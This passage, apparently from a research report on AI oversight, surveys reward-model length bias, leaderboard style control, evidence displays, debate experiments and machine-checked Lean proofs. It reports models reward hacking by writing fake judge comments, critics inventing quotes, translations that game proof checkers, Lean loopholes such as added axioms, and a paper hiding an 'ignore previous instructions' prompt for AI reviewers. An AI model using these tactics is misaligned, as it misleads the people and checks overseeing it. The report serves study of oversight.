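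| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens, before → after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the untrained model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the untrained model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

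Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards only within each bin. On WebGPT, nearly all of the improvement in reward came from answers getting longer.

The length-only reward was 1 − |n/L − 1|, where n is the number of tokens in the answer and L is a target, such as 156. It did not depend on the answer's content, yet training on it produced about the same win rates as training on the learned reward. A simulated panel of language models picked the winners, and such judges may favour length. But that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the model trained for length alone averaged only 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from a model without this training gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model ruled out repetitive filler,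 so the model had to lengthen its answers with description.

They also tracked the reward model's predictions on individual comparisons during training. For most comparisons, it scored the two responses about equally. When it was confident, it tended to favor the longer response, even when that was the wrong choice.

Newer reward models often have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four that score near the top of a public leaderboard and an older one based on the DeBERTa language model. They used school maths questions, each with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a right answer (171 words) and a padded version of the right answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias would pick the right answer over the wrong one as often with padding as without. The older model beat chance only when the right answer was padded. Several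 of the newer ones did worse with padding, apparently because their developers overcorrected when curating the training data to remove a preference for long answers.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers in an answer, as well as its length.

### Predicting the verdict at equal length

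AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. A model's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what that win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fitted this logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x]

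Here m is the model, b is the baseline, and θ is a model's general strength. Δ is how much longer the model's answer is, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight of length in the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so making a very long answer even longer has little further effect. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γ_x, which affects models differently (ψ). Once the regression is fitted, setting Δ to zero removes the length term and leaves the corrected win rate.

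In a hypothetical example, a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline (θ_m − θ_b = −0.4), the length coefficient φ is 1, and the difficulty term is zero. If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76 and the predicted win rate is logistic(0.36), or 59%. At equal length, the predicted win rate is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model's apparent lead came from its longer answers.

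Before the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers to 64.3% when it asked for detail. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places in the ranking. The models that fell furthest were open models that had gone through preference training.

The corrected ranking also came closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the gain narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This suggests that the automatic judge weighted length more heavily than people did. It doesn't prove that the corrected scores measure quality, because Arena voters may favour long answers too.

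Dubois and colleagues found a way to exploit the correction. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lost, but the regression attributed the losses to their length, so a win rate of 3.7% before correction became 25.9% after it. A mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute results to the model first and length second, reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

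### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's ranking assigns each model a strength, β, chosen so that differences in strength best predict users' votes. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group behind the site, adds four features of the answers to this prediction: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The probability that answer A beats answer B becomes logistic(β_A − β_B + γ·z), where z holds the differences in these features and γ their weights.

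Each difference is (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the two answers' values, rescaled to make the weights comparable. Before rescaling, a 20-token gap gives a difference of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. When the regression left out length, the weight on lists was 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists may have been a preference for longer answers.

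| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ChatGPT version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting correction than from the length correction, even though formatting had smaller weights. A small weight can still change a model's rank considerably if the model's formatting differs greatly from that of models with similar scores.

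The Arena team later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). Other rankings have adopted the idea, including the one in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's release of the open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 gave a rough test of how well style control works. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second. With style control it fell to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the Arena added it, The Decoder (2025) reported in an update.

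The Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Willison (2025) quotes their statement that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". They also tightened their rules. Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental", but heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Meta didn't say the results came from a different model than the free one. On a separate index of capabilities, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* placed Maverick 15th of 101 models at its release.

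Style control lowered the experimental version by three places, but that version ranked 30 places above the other one. If the two were about equally capable, most of the experimental version's advantage came from something the four style features didn't measure, such as tone. However, ranks exaggerate the gap because many models had nearly equal scores. The versions' answers may also have differed in quality, and nobody outside Meta could tell from the rankings how much of the gap came from quality and how much from style.

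### Training reward models to ignore length

Correcting a leaderboard does not change the reward model used in training. The simplest way to correct the reward model is to balance its preference data by removing comparisons until longer answers win and lose equally often at each difference in length. Singhal and colleagues tried this on all three datasets. Balancing removed the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT and Stack but barely reduced it on RLCD, from 0.67 to 0.62. Accuracy in predicting preferences fell by 7 to 9 percentage points, leaving it at 52.6% on WebGPT, little better than chance.

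Even a better reward model can be expected to show some of that loss, because the preferences used to measure accuracy also favor long answers. On Stack, training with the balanced data produced answers of 148 tokens instead of 257, and the simulated judges preferred the shorter ones 57% of the time.

Another approach is to train two reward models together, with one meant to learn the bias toward length. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, paired a main model of 7 billion parameters with a small model of 560 million. They added random noise to the small model's input, which obscured the meaning of the text but not its length. During training they multiplied the two models' outputs, which reduced the pressure on the main model to learn whatever the small model could predict from length. They then discarded the small model and trained the language model with only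 the main one.

In the clearest test by Shen and colleagues, average answer length after training was 586 instead of 689. Human judges gave the new method 57.5% of the points against ordinary preference training, with a tie counting as half a point. The method only partly separated reward from length, since the correlation between them fell only from 0.18 to 0.14 for that model and from 0.39 to 0.24 for another. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the small number of answers that people judged.

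Fein and colleagues corrected a reward model after training. Just before it scores an answer, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. They averaged these lists separately for padded correct answers and concise correct answers, and used the difference between the averages as the direction, p, that represents verbosity. They then scaled p to length 1 and replaced h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the part of h that lies along p.

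The correction works whether the original bias favours long answers or short ones, and it had little effect on accuracy. The five reward models' average accuracy on a general test fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to each maths question, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Rewriting answers into one style

A trusted model that rewrites answers before anyone rates them could also give them all the same plain style and about the same length. Nobody would then have to list every feature that might sway a rating, because the rewriting would remove differences in headings, emoji and tone together.

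Fein and colleagues found that rewriting a correct answer at greater length changed the verdicts of all five reward models, which is indirect evidence that holding answers to a common length should remove some errors. They also found that reward models score text higher or lower when it resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations between score and resemblance were weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models, and the researchers doubted that subtracting a single direction would remove them. If one model rewrote every answer, this bias would affect them all about equally.

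A rewriter might fix a mistake without the evaluator knowing, drop an important qualification or add an error, so the evaluator could end up judging the rewriter's changes rather than the original answer. The rewriter also can't make a 50-word answer and a 500-word answer the same length without cutting material from one or padding the other. In the earlier beam example, cutting the calculation from a good answer would leave an evaluator with less to check.

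### When the longer answer is better

That calculation illustrates the main objection to every correction described here. An answer that works out the stress in the beam is longer than one that just says "unsafe", and an evaluator has good reason to prefer it. A regression based only on which answers won and how long they were may attribute the value of the calculation to length and subtract it.

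LMSYS similarly warns that answers that show their reasoning may be both longer and better. Its analysis didn't vary length at random, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. The later work on tone has the same problem, because cheerful answers might also be better.

A correlation between reward and length does not by itself show bias. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models in Fein and colleagues' tests, gave higher rewards to longer answers on a broad set of questions (a correlation of 0.27), yet its family of models was among those trained to avoid favouring verbosity. Comparing a right answer with a padded copy of itself is a better test, because both are equally correct. This comparison is hard to make for open-ended questions, where nobody can reliably say which answer is right.

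Removing the overall correlation between reward and length can worsen length bias in individual comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a method that adjusts rewards using a smooth function of length. On AlpacaEval's instructions, the method cut the average correlation across all questions from 0.32 to 0.04. But reward models are used to compare answers to the same question, and in those comparisons all four of the newer models ended up favouring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger length bias than before the adjustment.

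### What training exploits next

A reward model that stops rewarding length still rewards whatever else evaluators like, probably including confidence. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Hedges also add words, so pressure to be brief further discourages them.

Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with a current reward model and subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They compared no penalty (λ = 0) with penalties of 4 and 8, training four copies of the model at each setting.

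| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The model's answers became shorter, more confident and more often wrong. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes. The reward for confidence may have reduced accuracy, but shorter answers may also have left the model less room to reason. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have concluded that the correction worked.

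Penalising length could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In their own training runs, however, the length penalty did not clearly increase flattery.

They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a correction that worked from one that shifted the bias elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. This is because the outcome depends on which answers the trained model writes, and the same corrected reward model can lead two starting models to different results. Developers therefore have to train a model with the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select answers, and then measure other features as well as length. Lamparth and colleagues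 reviewed 30 published corrections. For 12 of them, researchers reported better answers from the resulting model but didn't track enough other features to rule out a shift. For 13, researchers didn't measure whether the model's answers improved. For the other five, true quality fell in at least one setting.

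## Do evaluators judge better when they see evidence and not explanations?

Another option, besides correcting ratings for length, is to show evaluators the model's evidence but not its reasoning or conclusion. In the most detailed test of this, people checking facts became more accurate when they saw web sources that an AI had found. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they accepted many more of its mistakes. But the sources improved accuracy by only about six percentage points, and this gain disappeared once the evaluators had more practice.

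### One fact-check, shown in different ways

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues ran this test at Google DeepMind. They asked people from the survey site Prolific whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled the sentences.

The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, explained what the quotes implied and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. They took the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence.

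Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual evaluators 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people did better. Jain and colleagues therefore compared displays on those 280 sentences, with about 72 people per display. Everyone could also search the web themselves.

| What evaluators saw | Accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
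|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full fact-checks with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is inferred from the other figures in its row. A figure caption in the paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, which would make the gain from quotes only four points, but 67.3% fits the two right-hand columns better.

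Search results with quotes were the only display that significantly raised accuracy. They raised it when the AI was right and did not measurably lower it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but lowered accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. Evaluators also relied too much on a verdict that came with a confidence score and no reasoning. A wrong verdict shown alone lowered their accuracy too, but not significantly.

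Evaluators were 73.3% accurate with the quotes and 69.8% accurate with the full display, a difference that could be due to chance. The kinds of mistakes they made differed more clearly. If a display leads evaluators to accept more wrong answers, preference training can reward more of them, even if average accuracy stays the same.

Paying a bonus for accuracy did not reduce the over-reliance, but practice changed the results. In a later round, when the evaluators had more experience, they judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly without assistance. Quotes no longer helped significantly, and the full display with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The reason to hide the AI's verdict from these evaluators was to avoid that loss of accuracy.

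The assistant in the experiment was also cooperative. Jain and colleagues trained it on fact-checks written by skilled people, so its training gave it no incentive to fool the evaluators. Preference training might instead teach a model to choose quotes that win approval, like the data sheet in the earlier beam example.

### Explanations that are wrong but convincing

An earlier experiment found a similar trade-off with GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and others saw an explanation and verdict that ChatGPT had written from the same paragraphs.

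| | No help | Wikipedia paragraphs | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| When the explanation was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| When the explanation was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Minutes per claim | Not compared | 2.53 | 1.01 |

The explanations saved time and were about as useful as the paragraphs on average, but when they were wrong, people did worse than if they had guessed. Some participants said they had trusted an explanation because it quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong.

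These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a model's explanations must be right before they help evaluators more than source paragraphs do. If p is the share of explanations that are right, accuracy in percent is 87p + 35(1 − p) with explanations and 79p + 54(1 − p) with paragraphs. The two are equal when p is about 70%. The same calculation for the DeepMind study gives a break-even point of about 74%. ChatGPT's explanations were right 78% of the time, just above the break-even point for its study, but DeepMind's assistant was right on only 60.5% of the difficult sentences, well below the point for its own.

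The estimate assumes that people trust a model equally whatever its error rate, and Si and colleagues had only 16 people per condition. The estimate still suggests that explanations are most harmful on the questions where evaluators most need help, because the model often gets those wrong.

Both experiments showed the verdict along with the explanation, so either could have caused the over-reliance. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Their 320 participants saw a table of facts about a person and judged whether that person earned more than a certain amount or, in another version, would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

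Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People who saw a neutral explanation followed the prediction significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further. A ban on rhetoric would not have removed the neutral explanations, which had the largest effect.

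These explanations drew on facts already in the table, so they added little new evidence. An explanation that points to something the evaluator has missed could be more useful. Participants also learned the right answer after each decision, unlike most evaluators in preference training.

Other kinds of assistance can have the same effect. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 items from eight datasets, whose tasks included spotting deception by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one condition, evaluators chose among up to three answers suggested by Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. In another, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and answered most of them.

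Shi and colleagues took the most common answer from three evaluators. On the questions Claude got wrong, that answer was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when evaluators saw Claude's suggestions. On the questions Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy changed little (62.5% without help, 61.7% with Claude and 64.5% with Gemini) because evaluators did better on the questions the models got right. Developers who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the loss. The comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not have caused all of the loss, and neither condition tested evidence on its own.

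Even a perfect display can help only a little if people are rarely right when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and that combining human and AI judgments improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points. Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement, with people right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items for Claude and 13.2% for Gemini.

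### What a checked quote proves

Showing only evidence helps little if the model can invent it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue about stories that the judge could not read, and used a simple program to check the models' quotes.

1. The model puts a marker around any words that it presents as a quote.
2. The program searches the story for exactly those words.
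3. If it finds them, it labels the quote as verified. Otherwise it labels the quote as unverified.
4. The judge sees the labels, along with an instruction to trust only verified quotes.

The check is easy to run, and persuasive writing by the model can't change its result. Chandna and colleagues used a similar label when they fixed the reading experiment on misleading answers. But the label proves only that the words appear in the source.

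Suppose a story contains the sentence "Nobody who had seen the engine believed the ship was safe." A model could quote "the ship was safe" and receive a verified label. Requiring quotes to be whole sentences would prevent this, but the model could still quote a character who is lying, or a statement that later events prove wrong. It could also leave out the passage that settles the question. Someone has to know the rest of the story to catch these problems.

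### Debates about stories the judge can't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* tested how much an opponent helps in a debate where people are both the debaters and the judge. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, read a science fiction story and argued for two different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the excerpts they chose to quote.

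For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of checked quotes. The single adviser's limits were twice as high, so judges could receive the same amount of text and evidence per round in both formats.

Khan and colleagues used similar stories but had language models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, write the arguments. They allowed each debater 150 words per turn and the single adviser 300, so both formats had a limit of 900 words over three rounds. To make the arguments more persuasive, they generated 16 versions of each and had another model pick the one most likely to convince the judge.

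| Who argued and who judged | No advice | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People argued, people judged | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4-Turbo argued, people judged | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo argued, GPT-4-Turbo judged | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Both formats had the same length limits and quote checks, so these restrictions can't explain why debate did better. The most likely cause is the presence of an opponent. Neither experiment removed the limits to measure their effect.

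The debates between people give a second reason to think that having an opponent made judges more accurate. Judges were less accurate with a single adviser than in a debate, even though they had seen more of the story by the end (5.8% against 3.5%). Single advisers quoted more per round than the two debaters did together (402 characters against 362), and their sessions lasted longer. In 52% of the wrong judgments with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

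An evidence-only rule may still be worth having because it greatly reduces what a model can say. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, so one contains at most about 6.9 million different excerpts of up to 250 characters (27,700 × 250, or 22.7 bits). That is fewer than the 10^8 messages that Christiano would feel fairly safe relying on, but the number of possible pairs of excerpts exceeds that limit. The debaters had at least 500 characters per turn for their own prose, so neither experiment shows how judges would do with quotes alone.

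Khan and colleagues' results also hint at what training would do. As they selected more strongly for persuasive arguments, a GPT-4-Turbo judge became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. The word limit and quote labels were in place throughout, but they didn't prevent the drop in accuracy with a single adviser.

These results are from older models, and weak debaters can remove debate's advantage. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges were right 78% of the time when GPT-4 models debated and 80% when GPT-4 was a single adviser. GPT-4 quoted little, often repeated quotes it had already used, and argued poorly for wrong answers. The task also favoured debate, because a short passage can often settle a question about a story. Short passages don't help with obfuscated arguments, where neither side can find the flaw.

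### What happens when models train against the judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) moved from selecting arguments to training models. RLAIF is preference training with feedback from a model instead of people. The main model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right without seeing the correct answer. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes became the reward.

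With no critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy eventually fell. The solver learned to write fake comments from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%.

In the debate version, a copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge voted, and earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The solver didn't develop the same tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program rewarded correct answers directly. It also stayed near its peak much longer. Part of that stability may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch training the critic.

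In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues then asked it for at most 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted points in proportion to any excess. All three limits kept training stable, although at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. The researchers warn that critiques this short may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

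When the solver had to write numbered steps with a character limit on each, and no critic was added, its accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that following the format left the solver less capacity for the maths. They didn't test a plain word limit on the solver, so a looser restriction might have worked better.

Showing the judge a second solution to compare with the first didn't help either. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Preference training that relies on comparisons may have the same problem.

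The opponent's ability to answer specific claims seems to be what matters. In the DeepMind study, evaluators who saw two full fact-checks with opposite verdicts did no better than evaluators without help. Neither fact-check responded to the other, and Jain and colleagues note that the display was long and that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. Si and colleagues found that explanations for and against a claim reduced over-reliance, but people were no more accurate than with the Wikipedia paragraphs. In the debates between people, judges made 25% of their mistakes when they stopped at the first round, before either side could reply.

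The judge must also be able to tell a good reply from a bluff. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotes from the solver's work and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the solver's replies also used capitals and accusations.

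A quote check like Khan and colleagues' could have exposed the invented quotes by comparing them with the solver's text. It would not have caught the false claims about misreading the problem, which the judge could assess only by following the maths.

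## Can a machine-checked proof replace an argument that a person must judge?

For some mathematical claims, people or AI models can write a proof in a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step. If the software accepts the proof, an evaluator can believe the theorem without reading the argument. The evaluator still has to understand what the theorem says, because even a perfect proof can be worthless if the theorem is stated wrongly or carelessly.

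### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a widely used proof assistant. The fact that two even numbers add up to an even number shows how it works.

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's language. Here it would be: for all whole numbers a and b, if a = 2k for some k and b = 2m for some m, then a + b = 2n for some n.
2. A person or a model supplies the proof, which in this case is to take n = k + m and use the rule that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).
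3. Lean expands this into a complete record, in which every step applies a basic logical rule or a theorem that Lean has already accepted.
4. A small program called the kernel checks each step and confirms that the result matches the statement. It accepts the whole proof or rejects it.

The proof may be thousands of times longer than the statement, and the software that found it may be buggy or deceptive. Neither matters if the kernel works, because the kernel checks only the finished proof. Programmers have written independent kernels, so a cautious reader can check the same proof with more than one.

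A model could still make a Lean file pass without proving anything useful. Lean accepts the keyword "sorry" as a temporary placeholder for a missing proof, and it accepts axioms, which are assumptions, without proof. A model that added the axiom 0 = 1 could prove any statement. It could also define "even" so that every number qualified. The evaluator therefore has to read not only the verdict but also the statement, its definitions and the list of assumptions, which Lean can print.

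A machine-checked proof can greatly reduce how much a person has to read. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results by an internal model, each with a formal proof. The document is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who only wants to know whether the results are true can skip most of it.

An evaluator can skip judging the proof only if they know that the model proved the statement they read. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using software to compare each finished proof with them. On Lean's own leaderboard for AI systems, new problems similarly go through a careful review before they join the benchmark, and a program checks the solutions.

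### Should anyone read the proof?

A pass-or-fail verdict has only two possible values, so it leaves almost no room for persuasion. The proof itself leaves much more, because the same theorem can be proved in many ways. A proof with 100 places where either of two steps would work has 2^100 valid versions, or about 10^30, which is enough to reach Christiano's "fairly unsafe" mark. Lean files can also contain comments in ordinary language, which the kernel ignores.

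A commenter in the online discussions of Oracles suggested that the proofs of some theorems might be harmful. The idea rests on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which lets people treat proofs as programs. If most programs that do a certain job are dangerous, most proofs of the corresponding theorem might be too. The same commenter had considered asking for the shortest proof, so that the Oracle would have no choice about what to write. But someone would then have to rule out every shorter proof, which is impractical for long proofs. Showing people only the proof checker's verdict is much simpler.

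The danger to human readers is speculative. Hidden messages to AI evaluators already exist, though not in Lean proofs. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a preprint with a tiny instruction hidden in a figure, in the same colour as the graph, telling any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and write a favourable review. A developer who uses a language model to judge proofs would also have reason to show it only the kernel's verdict.

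Hiding the proof doesn't help if the model chooses which theorems to prove, because it can mislead people by selecting true theorems, just as it can by selecting true facts. A person has to choose the statement first for the checker's verdict to carry only one bit of information.

### A program that sorts nothing

Lean can also check proofs about programs. Suppose a developer wants a program f that sorts lists of numbers. The developer's specification says that for every list x, f(x) is in ascending order. The model submits a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the program meets the specification, and the proof takes about one line.

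The developer can fix the specification by adding "and contains the same items", but must say what that means when an item appears twice. Three possible outputs for the input 3, 1, 3 compare as follows.

| Output | In ascending order | Same values | Same values, equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The strictest wording allows exactly one correct output for each input. Lean can also check a proof that this output is unique, which would show the developer that the model has no freedom left in what the program returns.

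A developer can test other specifications this way before asking for a program, by checking whether two different outputs would both pass and whether the difference matters. For example, if the program sorts a list of people by age, two 40-year-olds could appear in either order, which may be harmless in an address book but not in a queue for treatment. The specification also doesn't limit how long the program takes, so one too slow to be useful would pass.

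### How often does translation change the meaning?

Researchers increasingly use language models to turn ordinary mathematical statements into Lean, a process called autoformalisation. Lean can check that the result is grammatical, but not that it means the same thing as the original.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses a textbook theorem to show how small the differences can be. According to the theorem, a continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum somewhere in the set. A translation that doesn't require the set to be non-empty is false, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. A translation can also reverse the order of "there is" and "for every". In the theorem, there is one point x where the function is at least as large as at every other point y. In the reversed version, for every y there is some x where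 the function is at least as large as at y, which is trivially true because x can be y itself.

If an error makes a statement too strong and therefore false, nobody can prove it, so the mistake is likely to be noticed. The proof checker will accept a proof of a statement that an error has made too weak and therefore trivial. A model rewarded for every accepted proof would thus earn nothing from the first kind of error and the full reward from the second.

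A pilot study in *The Faithfulness Gap* found some change of meaning in 19% of the statements that an advanced system translated from graduate-level analysis. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. It counted a translation as faithful only if Lean accepted its form and two language models from different families agreed that it kept the meaning. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations from the paper's own tool-using system, but only 57.7% also passed the language models' check.

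Feedback from Lean caused most of that system's improvement in the first figure, but nearly half of the improvement consisted of statements that failed the test of meaning. So the system got better at passing the checker partly by writing grammatical statements with the wrong meaning. The system was not trained against the checker, and such training could make the problem worse.

Newer models do much better. When GPT-5.2 judged translations, it accepted 83% of those by GPT-6 Astra, 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, and 21% of its own single attempts. These figures come from one AI judge and count grammatical failures, so they don't directly measure how often the meaning changed. But newer models also reviewed the rejected translations that were grammatical, and for six of the seven systems that made single attempts, they found that 78% to 100% were real errors. Zhang and colleagues checked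 this review against human labels.

All of this concerns university mathematics, where experts mostly agree on what the original statement means.

### A correct theorem with a wrong explanation

Even when a formal statement is faithful and its proof is valid, the prose that comes with it can still be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a proof that passed.

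When the only test is whether Lean accepts the result, a model has an incentive to repair or replace the written argument it is supposed to translate. This does no harm if the evaluator only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But if the evaluator also reads the written argument, the accepted proof makes that argument look more trustworthy than it is. A developer who rewards a model for its written argument whenever Lean accepts the proof could be rewarding wrong reasoning.

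Bastounis and colleagues found larger discrepancies in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time, with a paper and a Lean version. One estimate in the paper assumes control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean version needs five. In another step, the two versions use different methods and reach different bounds. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

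Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, because a phrase's meaning can depend on problems that no computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out translating most ordinary statements reliably.

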